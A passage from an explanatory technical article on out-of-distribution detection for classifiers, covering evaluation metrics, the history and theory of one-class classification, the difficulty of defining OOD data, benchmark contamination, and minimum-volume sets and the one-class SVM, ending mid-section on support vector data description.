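# Out-of-distribution detection as one-class classification over inputs and over network outputs

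## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and one-class classification

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most work on it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal or kinds of engine fault. Developers normally assume that the inputs a classifier receives in use will come from the same source as its training examples. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two cases where this assumption fails. In one, users upload selfies to a program that recognises food. In the other, a self-driving car encounters an object absent from its training data. In both cases the system should decline to answer, and the car should hand control to a person.

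An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Researchers disagree about how to define "the same source" from a finite set of examples, but this rough definition is enough to see where a classifier goes wrong.

### How a classifier answers

Suppose someone has trained a neural network to tell cats from dogs and now shows it a photograph of an aeroplane. The photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the numbers in the last hidden layer are the features, an internal description of the picture that training has shaped to separate cats from dogs. Nothing in training rewarded a feature for registering wings. The final layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, raw scores that can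 take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum runs over all the classes the network has.

Suppose the aeroplane photograph gets a logit of 1.2 for cat and −0.9 for dog. The exponentials are 3.32 and 0.41, and dividing each by their total gives 0.89 for cat and 0.11 for dog. This pair is the output distribution. Because of the division, its entries add up to one whatever the photograph shows, and there is no third entry for an aeroplane. The closest output to "neither" is 0.5 and 0.5, which is also the sensible output for a real animal that could be a cat or a dog.

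Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. With two classes, the probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 10 to both leaves the output unchanged. A picture with high logits for both classes can therefore get the same probabilities as a picture with low logits for both.

Tax (2001) illustrates the same problem with fruit in *One-class classification*, a doctoral thesis that set out much of the theory used below. He plots apples and pears by width and weight, and a line separates the two without error. He then adds an unusual apple in the lower right corner, far from all the others. The classifier labels it a pear because it lies on the pear side of the line. Tax adds that neural networks tend to give high confidence for objects far from their training set, and he recommends rejecting such objects before using the network's output.

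### Scores, thresholds and two ways of grading them

A detector uses a score, which gives each input a number, and a threshold to decide which inputs to reject. If higher scores mean "more normal", the detector rejects every input that scores below the threshold. The score can be almost any function of the input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) tabulates 24 methods, whose scores include the error a network makes when it tries to reconstruct the input, the distance from the input's features to a fixed centre, and the largest probability in the output distribution.

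Take ten made-up scores, five for photographs of cats and dogs and five for aeroplanes.

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID (cats and dogs) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.62 |
| OOD (aeroplanes) | 0.95, 0.71, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51 |

No threshold sorts these perfectly. One aeroplane outscores three of the animals, and one of the animals scores below two aeroplanes.

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input. So it is possible to get the number by counting pairs. There are 5 × 5 = 25 of them. The animals at 0.99 and 0.97 each beat all five aeroplanes, those at 0.93 and 0.88 each beat four, and the one at 0.62 beats three. That makes 21 wins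 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.84. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (A tie would count as half a win.)

FPR95 instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts, so lower is better. With only five animals, accepting four would be 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, and the threshold drops to 0.62. Two of the five aeroplanes score at least 0.62, so FPR95 is 40%.

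The two measures can react very differently to the same change, because FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical normal inputs. If the score of the lowest-scoring animal rises from 0.62 to 0.80, AUROC rises only from 0.84 to 0.88, while FPR95 halves from 40% to 20%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate". Yang and colleagues count ID inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. A false alarm in the everyday sense is the opposite mistake, rejecting an ID input. Both measures understate how much false alarms matter when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show aeroplanes, the rest show cats and dogs, and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. At the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, it catches 6 aeroplanes and rejects about 50 cats and dogs.

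### Learning from one class only

That calculation requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, in this case aeroplanes. Whoever builds the detector may have none, or may doubt that the ones they have resemble those the detector will receive later. The standard response is one-class classification, which uses only examples of the accepted class to fit a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. Despite the name, the accepted class may contain several ordinary classes. Tax's accepted class contains both apples and pears, and for the network above it would contain both cats and dogs.

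An ordinary two-class classifier has examples on both sides of its boundary to constrain where it lies, but a one-class classifier has examples on only one side. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, conclude that the one-class problem is generally harder, because the data give little guidance on how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. Tax's thesis adds that choosing which features to measure is harder still, and that a boundary closed on every side will probably need more training examples than one that only separates two groups.

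The errors are lopsided too. A developer can estimate how often a one-class classifier rejects inputs it should accept by testing it on normal examples held back from training. But normal examples contain no information about how often it accepts inputs it should reject. If the developer minimises only the error they can measure, the best rule is to accept everything. Salehi and colleagues describe the same problem for neural networks, where a network trained on data with a single label can do perfectly by assigning that label to every input, normal or not.

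Getting out of the trap takes an assumption about the inputs nobody has seen. Tax makes his explicit. Write $T$ for the target (accepted) class and $O$ for the outliers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input $x$ belongs to the target class:

$$p(T \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid T)\,p(T)}{p(x \mid T)\,p(T) + p(x \mid O)\,p(O)}$$

The term $p(x \mid O)$, how often outliers take the value $x$, is unknown. Tax assumes that it is the same everywhere in the region under consideration. Then $p(T \mid x)$ increases with $p(x \mid T)$, which can be estimated from normal examples, and the rule that accepts the fewest outliers has the accepted region with the smallest volume. Tax acknowledges that if the real outliers are not spread evenly, some other boundary would do better, and that there is no way to check the assumption without examples of outliers.

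### Where the idea came from, and why the other class is missing

The name "one-class classification" comes from target recognition, the problem of picking vehicles and other targets out of images. By 1975, remote-sensing researchers had already built what they called a single-class classifier, to avoid labelling every class they had no interest in. But the term that stuck came from Mary Moya of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, which Sandia lists under 1989, Moya found that a simple linear network could generalise within a class of vehicles but was incapable of "one-class generalization". A network that also received second-order inputs (products of pairs of input values) did better.

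*One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (Moya and colleagues, 1993) attributes the failure of many networks to their open decision boundaries. The line through Tax's fruit is open because everything on one side of it counts as a pear, however far away. One of the three networks in the paper's radar experiments scored 100% on both the known classes and objects from outside them, though its performance was sensitive to its settings and the amount of training. *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification* (Moya and Hush, 1996) describes a network that forms closed boundaries shaped like high-dimensional ellipsoids. Tax credits the term to the 1993 paper and other writers credit the 1996 one, but Moya had used it before either.

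Machine monitoring was the other early application, and it shows most clearly why examples of the rejected class are missing. Readings from a healthy machine are easy to collect, but Tax points out that collecting a proper set of faulty ones would require destroying the machine in all possible ways. Helicopter gearboxes were an early case. Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, trained a network to reconstruct spectra from a healthy electric motor, and in laboratory tests its reconstructions were worse for faulty motors. Engineers still consider alternatives to this approach. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance*, compare a model of healthy helicopter engines with a classifier that also learns from labelled faults.

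Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) wanted a classifier that would help nuclear plant operators diagnose transients, which are disturbances in a reactor's running, and would output "don't-know" for any kind of transient missing from its training data. They objected that the most popular type of neural network has no measure of how close a new reading is to the training data, so they used a type that does. They tested it on simulator data for a reactor at San Onofre in California. Their classifier went beyond one-class classification proper because it had to tell several known transients apart as well as detect new ones.

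Unfamiliar inputs are hard to sample representatively, even when they are cheap to collect. A developer could collect a million aeroplane photographs, but they would not represent everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. The accepted class can also be poorly sampled. Tax remarks that apples from one greengrocer are unlikely to represent apples in general.

### Neighbouring tasks and their names

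Several research communities work on nearly the same problem under different names, and they use the names loosely. An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class the network was not trained on, like the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, it belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples, like a cat in a blurred photograph.

In Yang and colleagues' scheme, anomaly detection covers either kind of departure from a predefined normality, while novelty detection covers only new classes. Open-set recognition involves both detecting new classes and classifying the inputs it accepts. OOD detection usually involves the same two tasks, and differs from open-set recognition mostly in how people test it. In a typical open-set test, researchers train a model on six of the ten handwritten digits and use the other four as unknowns. In a typical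 OOD test, they train it on one whole dataset, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles, and take the unknowns from another, such as pictures of house numbers. Work on OOD detection also more readily allows extra training data from outside the known classes.

Outlier detection is less closely related to one-class classification. The analyst wants to find the bad examples in a single data set where they are already mixed in and unlabelled. In *One-Class Classification*, Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) call this an unsupervised problem and one-class classification a supervised one, because the latter starts from examples that someone has confirmed belong to the class. They warn that methods for one do not transfer directly to the other. Surveys define these tasks differently, and Salehi and colleagues instead describe anomaly detection as the task whose training data may contain unlabelled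 anomalies.

### Four answers to what a detector should accept

Researchers have used four criteria for what a detector should accept, and none of these names determines which to use. Many detectors accept typical inputs. They draw a boundary around the cat and dog photographs, or around the features of those photographs, and the aeroplane should fall outside it. Others accept expected outputs, meaning output distributions that resemble the ones the network returns for cats and dogs. An aeroplane with 0.89 for "cat" might well pass this test. A developer who is willing to specify what unfamiliar inputs look like can instead collect some, perhaps aeroplanes and street signs, and accept inputs unlike those. The fourth criterion is to accept the inputs the network gets right, wherever they came from. The detector should then keep a blurred cat that the network labels correctly and reject an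 ordinary cat that the network calls a dog.

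## Why "out of distribution" has no exact definition when only samples are known

An OOD input is roughly one that comes from a different source than the training data, but this definition has proved hard to make exact. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), the new edition of a shared benchmark for OOD detection, reports that earlier work, including theoretical papers, contains no formal definition of OOD data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) likewise notes that researchers agree that detecting OOD examples is important but not on how to define them formally.

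A careful author could fix some of this imprecision with tighter wording, but the rest remains because we can infer little about a distribution from a sample.

### One sample fits many distributions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, all taken in daylight. They could be a sample of "pets", a source that includes the occasional night photograph, or of "pets by daylight", which includes none. A new photograph of a cat at night is OOD if the source is "pets by daylight", but in-distribution and merely rare if the source is "pets". The 1,000 training examples are consistent with both sources, so they don't determine whether the new photograph is OOD.

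More data narrows the choice of distribution but doesn't settle it. If a share $q$ of the source's photographs are night shots, the chance of getting 1,000 daylight ones in a row is $(1-q)^{1000}$. That chance is about 0.00004 for a share of 1%, which the developer can therefore rule out, but 0.37 for a share of 0.1%, which remains plausible. A million daylight photographs would rule out a share of one in a thousand, but not one in a million.

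Daylight is also just one property someone thought to check. The same photographs might be a sample of pets in one city, or of pets whose owners have good cameras. They are even consistent with a distribution that contains only those 1,000 photographs, under which every new picture is OOD.

Knowing how the data was collected helps, but that knowledge comes from outside the sample. Yang and colleagues similarly say that an anomaly detection task should define "normal" in advance. In their example, a program flags anything other than a hotdog. French and American hotdogs both count as normal, and the designers assume that nobody will show the program a sketch.

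### A known distribution does not settle single inputs

Even if the developer learned the true source, two distributions could produce the same input. For example, every photograph from "pets by daylight" could also have come from "pets".

Suppose the average brightness of a photograph, measured on some scale, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 in the training source and 1 in another source. A brightness of 0.5 has the same probability density under both. A brightness of 3 has about 12 times the density under the other source, yet about one in 740 training photographs is brighter than that. The ratio of the two densities, called the likelihood ratio, can be computed only if someone first specifies the other source. Using the training density alone avoids this requirement, but its values depend on the reference measure, which defines how volume is measured.

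So whether an input was "drawn from another source" depends on its history, but a detector receives only the input. Large batches are easier to judge, since a thousand brightness readings with an average of 1 could not plausibly come from a bell curve around 0. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls a new data set OOD if its distribution differs from that of the training inputs, and it gives a parallel definition for a model's predictions on the set. Neither definition helps a detector that has to decide about one photograph at a time.

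### Almost every distribution is a different one

"Different" has no minimum size. If the training source is half cats and half dogs, a source with 51% cats is a different distribution, and everything drawn from it is OOD by the literal definition, including photographs that nobody could tell from the training set. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, give a less artificial case. A known object from an unseen viewpoint breaks the assumption that training and test inputs have the same distribution, but it need not be a novelty. (How many of these different distributions a detector must face also matters for the theorems on whether anyone can learn one at all.)

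Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this standard definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They worry that people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate OOD data into four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For the pet photographs, a transformed distribution might contain blurred copies, a related one pets in another country, a complement one everything except cats and dogs, and a synthetic one images constructed for a test.

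Farquhar and Gal also offer a template for stating which kind of shift a paper covers. The template makes claims about detectors easier to compare, and it would help keep readers from mistaking a result on blurred images for a result on new animals. It does not determine whether the cat at night is inside or outside the training distribution.

### Vanishing density and open space risk

Zhang and colleagues try to supply the missing formal definition. Let $p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)$ be the density of the training source over pairs of an input $x$ and its label $y$, and $p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)$ that of another source. The other source is OOD if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $D$ such that

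$$\iint_D p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \iint_D p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0.$$

A probability smaller than every positive number is zero. The definition therefore requires regions with zero probability under the training source and probability as close to 1 as one likes under the other source, so the two sources must not overlap. The source with 51% cats is then not OOD, but neither is the second bell curve, even if its centre is moved to 1,000, because a bell curve gives some probability to every interval. Two sources that far apart would be OOD for most purposes.

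If the definition also includes the label $y$, another source that uses only new labels is OOD whatever its inputs look like, because the region "any input, with a new label" contains all of that source and none of the training source. For a network trained on "cat" and "dog", husky photographs labelled "husky" would be OOD, but the same photographs labelled "dog" might not be. The detector would have to treat identical files differently without seeing their labels.

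Zhang and colleagues also hold that a blurred photograph of a dog remains in-distribution, because "dog" is a known class. But under their formal definition, the photograph is out-of-distribution if the training source never produces blurred photographs, and a finite sample cannot show that it never does.

Their second definition sets the detector's objective, which they adapt from earlier work on open-set recognition. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the detector accepts an input and 0 if it rejects it. The aim is to minimise the open space risk:

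$$R_O(f) = \frac{\iint f(x)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy}{\iint f(x)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy + \iint f(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy}$$

This is the OOD share of accepted inputs when both sources are equally common. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 0.30. But the formula has no penalty for false alarms. A detector that accepts one cat photograph in a hundred and rejects everything else has a risk of zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers mostly use AUROC and similar measures instead, and that the underlying classification task matters too.

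### Unseen labels

In practice their benchmark uses a simpler rule, which counts an image as OOD if its true label is not on the classifier's list. This rule is clear in many cases. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) criticises the whole concept but accepts that a dinosaur is clearly OOD for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks.

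The rule works only as well as the labels do. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that semantic shift, a change of class, is ambiguous. If the training data include the class "dog", benchmarks differ in whether they count a sketch of a dog, or a breed the network has never seen, as OOD.

Long and colleagues tested how the choice of training classes affects detection. Of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, 126 are dogs, mostly individual breeds. They trained one network with 100 of these merged into a single "dog" class, alongside 99 non-dog classes, and a second network with the 100 dog classes kept separate. They then tested whether 15 detection methods could distinguish the 26 remaining dog classes from the 100 used in training. Every method had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance, when the classes were merged, but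 most exceeded 0.7 when they were separate. The simplest method, which scores an image by its largest output probability, rose from 0.51 to 0.74.

A second experiment used the same images and changed only what the labels described. The same simple method detected new objects with an AUROC of 0.75 when the network had learned to sort the images by object, but only 0.51 when it had learned to sort them by visual style, such as sketch or painting.

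Long and colleagues conclude that OOD test samples should differ from the training data in ways that the training labels make a network sensitive to. By this standard, an unseen dog breed is a fair test for an ImageNet-1K network, whose labels distinguish breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 network, which has only the label "dog". This is sensible advice for comparing detection methods, because a test can't rank them if they all perform at chance. As a definition of OOD, it is nearly circular because it excludes the inputs that a detector is bound to miss. A user may still need unfamiliar breeds flagged when the network has only learned "dog".

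### Falling accuracy

Another way to repair the definition is to use what the classifier gets right instead of densities or labels. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a trained network's accuracy at each one.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

These numbers don't show where the images leave the distribution. At factor 2, the network's accuracy has fallen by 13 percentage points, but it still classifies four in five images correctly. At factor 4, it gets most images wrong, but far fewer than it would by guessing among ten classes. Guérin and colleagues also ask whether one of the most heavily brightened pictures, originally of a dog, should keep its label. This question is also a problem for the rule about unseen labels.

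Guérin and colleagues suggest that one could call a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a level chosen by the user. A level of 0.85 puts the cut before brightness factor 2, and a level of 0.75 puts it after. Once the level is fixed, this definition is unambiguous, but it depends on the network and doesn't carry over from sets to single images. In their illustration, the network labels one cat correctly at all four brightness levels and mislabels a frog in its original form. A user who rejected the whole factor-4 set would reject the correctly labeled cat, and one who accepted the whole original set would accept the mislabeled frog. They conclude that it would be better to judge detectors on whether they catch the network's errors, whatever the source of the input.

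### The range of the training data

One possible definition calls an input in-distribution if it lies within the range of the training examples. The usual definition of this range is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They start from a known theorem about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lands inside the hull goes to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For $d = 100$, this threshold is already about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, one for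 each colour value of each pixel.

Real images are not evenly spread in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues checked standard image datasets, using larger and larger patches from the centre of each picture. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially and became negligible long before the patch covered the picture. The share also fell when they used more features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. With 10 features chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the hull, and with 30 features none did.

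Guérin and colleagues conclude from this that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. The finite-sample argument supports that conclusion, but the hull result is weaker support than it looks, because the hull depends on the coordinates. For example, if the training examples are at the two ends of an arc and the test examples are along it, the test examples lie inside the hull when position is measured along the arc, but outside it in the plane, where the hull is the straight line joining the two ends.

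*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) makes this objection and tests it on small networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. Each network has 128 features in its last hidden layer, which a second network compressed to 8 or even 4 numbers while preserving the classifier's accuracy. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull, but closeness to individual training examples predicted whether the classifier would be right better than membership of the hull did. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that in pixel space, ordinary test images lie outside the hull but much nearer to it than images with shuffled pixels do. An ordinary test image can therefore be outside the range of the training data and still be close to it, and how close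 depends on the space one measures in.

### The convention that stands in for a definition

Since there is no exact definition, benchmarks by convention count the test split of the training data set as ID and some other data set as OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use 9,000 of its test images as ID. They use other collections of object photographs as "near-OOD", and digits, textures and scenes as "far-OOD". For ImageNet-1K, they found it hard to separate near from far by meaning because the 1,000 classes cover so much, so they grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them.

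Researchers are largely free to choose the other data set. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern in the data sets used. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues complain that the standard sets differ from the training data in arbitrary ways and that the best detectors already get nearly perfect results on them.

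Researchers also choose what counts as ID. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet-1K test, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors, even though the network and the OOD images stayed the same. For the method that uses the largest output probability, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. They say that PyTorch-OOD, a competing library of tests, gives detectors higher scores for rejecting such pictures.

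### When the "OOD" images contain known classes

The convention also assumes that the other data set contains no images of ID classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) counted how many of 400 random images from each OOD data set commonly used for ImageNet-1K showed an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

| Test set, supposedly OOD | Images showing an ID class |
|---|---|
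| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases the picture happens to contain an object from a known class, like the zebras among the images of striped textures.

A better classifier can score worse on an OOD test when the test images contain ID objects. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a picture of a flying fox (a large bat) has oranges, an ID class, in the background. A strong network recognises the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counts as a failure to reject the image. A weaker network wrongly predicts a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is below the threshold, so the test counts this as a correct detection.

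ID images in an OOD test set can greatly inflate a detector's FPR95. If 57% of the set is really ID, a perfect detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID images will accept about 54% of the set, so its measured FPR95 will be about 54% instead of 0. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. On Species, it fell by about 26 points for one method and about 33 for another, so the contamination had distorted comparisons between detectors as well as their individual scores.

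Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping images from two of their CIFAR-10 test sets, 1,203 from one and 1,305 from the other. But their near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K includes SSB-hard, where 41.6% of the images are contaminated. If those images score like ordinary ID images, an otherwise perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. This assumption is rough, because an image with a known object in the background may score lower than one with the object in the centre. Still, the best of the ten methods that Long and colleagues ran on SSB-hard reached 0.77.

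They trained a simple classifier on labelled examples from both datasets, and it separated SSB-hard from ImageNet-1K with an AUROC of 0.97. They infer that detectors have a lot of room to improve, but some of that gain would probably come from rejecting pictures of known classes because they come from a different collection. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the definition of OOD.

### What a vague concept can still support

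"Out of distribution" is still a useful term without an exact definition. "Heap" has no exact definition either, but people can tell a heap of sand from three grains. Long and colleagues made this comparison in another 2024 paper, which treats the shift away from the training data as a matter of degree. A benchmark can leave out the borderline cases.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built their own test set, NINCO, in this way. They inspected every image and dropped any in which they could not decide whether a known object was present. They also excluded classes that fitted any reasonable reading of an ImageNet-1K label. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the label "orangutan" could cover them, even though the scientific name beside it refers to the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals because the label "sea lion" does not cover them. NINCO has 5,879 images in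 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates on NINCO and on ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set, with 31,807 images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues added synthetic images called OOD unit-tests, which look nothing like photographs and some of which imitate a failing camera. A surprising number of detectors did poorly on these, including some that did well on natural images. This finding doesn't depend on the exact definition of OOD, since hardly any definition would count such images as in-distribution.

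Clear cases provide limited evidence. Guérin and colleagues criticize a similar data set, which kept only the images that two human annotators both judged OOD. They object that images that are hard for people need not be hard for a network, and that the data set leaves open what to do with less clear images, which a car's camera will also record. The 64 classes in NINCO were also selected rather than sampled at random, and Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that nobody can sample at random from all the concepts that might turn up in use.

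Shafaei and colleagues measured how much the choice of outliers can matter. They set each method's threshold with one outlier data set and tested the method on a different one, over 308 combinations of three data sets. The usual procedure, which uses the same outliers for both steps, had given overly optimistic results. With different outliers for each step, accuracy approached chance as the images became larger and more realistic.

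## Drawing a boundary around the inputs

Many detectors use only the input, not the classifier's output. They accept inputs in the region where the training data concentrate and reject all others. A network trained on cats and dogs may have no feature for an aeroplane's wings, but the wings are still in the photograph, so a model of normal inputs can use them to reject it. Building such a detector doesn't require collecting photographs of aeroplanes or guessing how the network will respond to them.

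In the early 1990s, Smyth argued in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that classifiers trained only to tell known classes apart have no built-in way of noticing unfamiliar data. He was working on monitoring the large ground antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. Engineers could train a network on the common faults, but an antenna has thousands of possible faults. Each is very unlikely, but one of them will probably occur eventually. Smyth therefore added a second model, which estimated how the sensor readings were distributed, and an extra state called "unknown".

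Smyth tested the combined system on a 34-metre antenna in California, with a network trained on the normal state and three faults. A few minutes into the test, before he had introduced any fault, the system reported the unknown state. The sensor record showed large disturbances of unknown origin, though the report had first looked like a false alarm. A network without the input model also detected something abnormal then, but classified it as one of the known faults. Smyth then left various known faults out of training and presented them later. The combined system classified all of them as unknown, which the network alone could not do. These were a few tests on one kind of machine, and the input model used only 2 of the 12 available features.

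*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* describes novel inputs as an important potential source of errors in neural networks used in industry, and examines how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on how novel its inputs are.

### Level sets and minimum-volume sets

"The region where the data concentrate" has an exact meaning once we choose how to measure volume. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are not concentrated. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the normal data, and let $\mu$ be the reference measure, which assigns each region a volume. The density $h(x)$ is then the probability under $Q$ per unit of volume near $x$. The density level set at level $\rho$ contains every input with $h(x) > \rho$, and the remaining inputs count as anomalies.

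Choosing $\rho$ is awkward because it depends on the units. If a developer records a pixel on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, its density falls by a factor of 255, and a level that accepted every input may now reject them all. It is easier to choose the share $\alpha$ of normal inputs to accept, say 95%, and look for the smallest region that contains that share:

$$G^*_\alpha = \arg\min_G \{\mu(G) : Q(G) \ge \alpha\}$$

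This is the minimum-volume set. Scott and Nowak (2006) point out in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* that multiplying all volumes by a constant changes the level set at a given $\rho$ but not the minimum-volume set.

The two definitions give the same regions, apart from ties in density. Suppose a region contains 95% of the data, but includes a patch of density 1 and leaves out a patch of density 3. In the first patch, 1% of the data takes up a volume of 0.01, while in the second it takes up only about 0.0033. Replacing that part of the first patch with the equivalent part of the second keeps the share at 95% and makes the region smaller. The smallest region can't be improved this way, so it must contain everything above some density and nothing below it.

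For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smallest region with 95% of the data runs from −1.96 to 1.96. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, stress that infinitely many other regions also contain 95%, such as everything below 1.64, or everything except a narrow strip around the mean, where the data are densest. All of these regions reject 5% of normal inputs, so a developer with only normal data can choose between them only by volume, which is measured with $\mu$.

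### The one-class support vector machine

A detector needs only a boundary around the normal inputs, and finding one directly is easier than estimating the density everywhere and then cutting it off at some level. The best-known method that finds the boundary directly is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) proposed in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted a simple region that a new normal input would fall outside of with at most a chosen probability, $\nu$.

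The method first maps each input $x$ to a vector $\Phi(x)$ in a space with many dimensions. There it looks for a plane that separates the training examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. In effect, the origin stands in for the missing second class. For $n$ training examples, the objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,r}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i - r \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge r - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

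The detector accepts an input if $w\cdot\Phi(x) \ge r$. The plane's distance from the origin is $r/\|w\|$, so the first and last terms push the plane away from the origin. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far a training example falls short of the plane, and the middle term penalizes this shortfall.

Nobody has to compute $\Phi$. The method needs only inner products between mapped inputs, and a kernel function $k(x,x')$ supplies those directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Introducing a multiplier $\alpha_i$ for each constraint and setting the derivatives to zero gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$. The problem then becomes

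$$\min_\alpha\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n},\quad \sum_i\alpha_i = 1.$$

(The weights $\alpha_i$ on the training examples are unrelated to the share $\alpha$ above.) The score of a new input $x$ is $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i,x)$, a sum of bumps centred on training examples. Only the examples with nonzero weight, called support vectors, contribute to the sum.

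The parameter $\nu$ caps the fraction of training examples that the detector falsely rejects. Every training example outside the boundary gets the maximum weight, $1/(\nu n)$, and the weights add up to 1, so at most $\nu n$ examples can be outside. Since no weight exceeds this maximum, at least $\nu n$ examples must have nonzero weight. These examples are the support vectors. With 1,000 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, the detector rejects at most 50 of them and has at least 50 support vectors. A guarantee on false alarms for new inputs takes further argument.

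If $\nu = 1$, every example must have the same weight, and the score is an ordinary density estimate made of equal bumps. For smaller $\nu$, the connection to density is less obvious. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, were the first to prove that the method converges to a density level set as the number of examples grows and the bumps become narrower.

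### The smallest enclosing ball

Tax and Duin's support vector data description (SVDD) uses a ball instead of a plane. It looks for the centre $a$ and radius $R$ of the smallest ball that contains most of the training examples:

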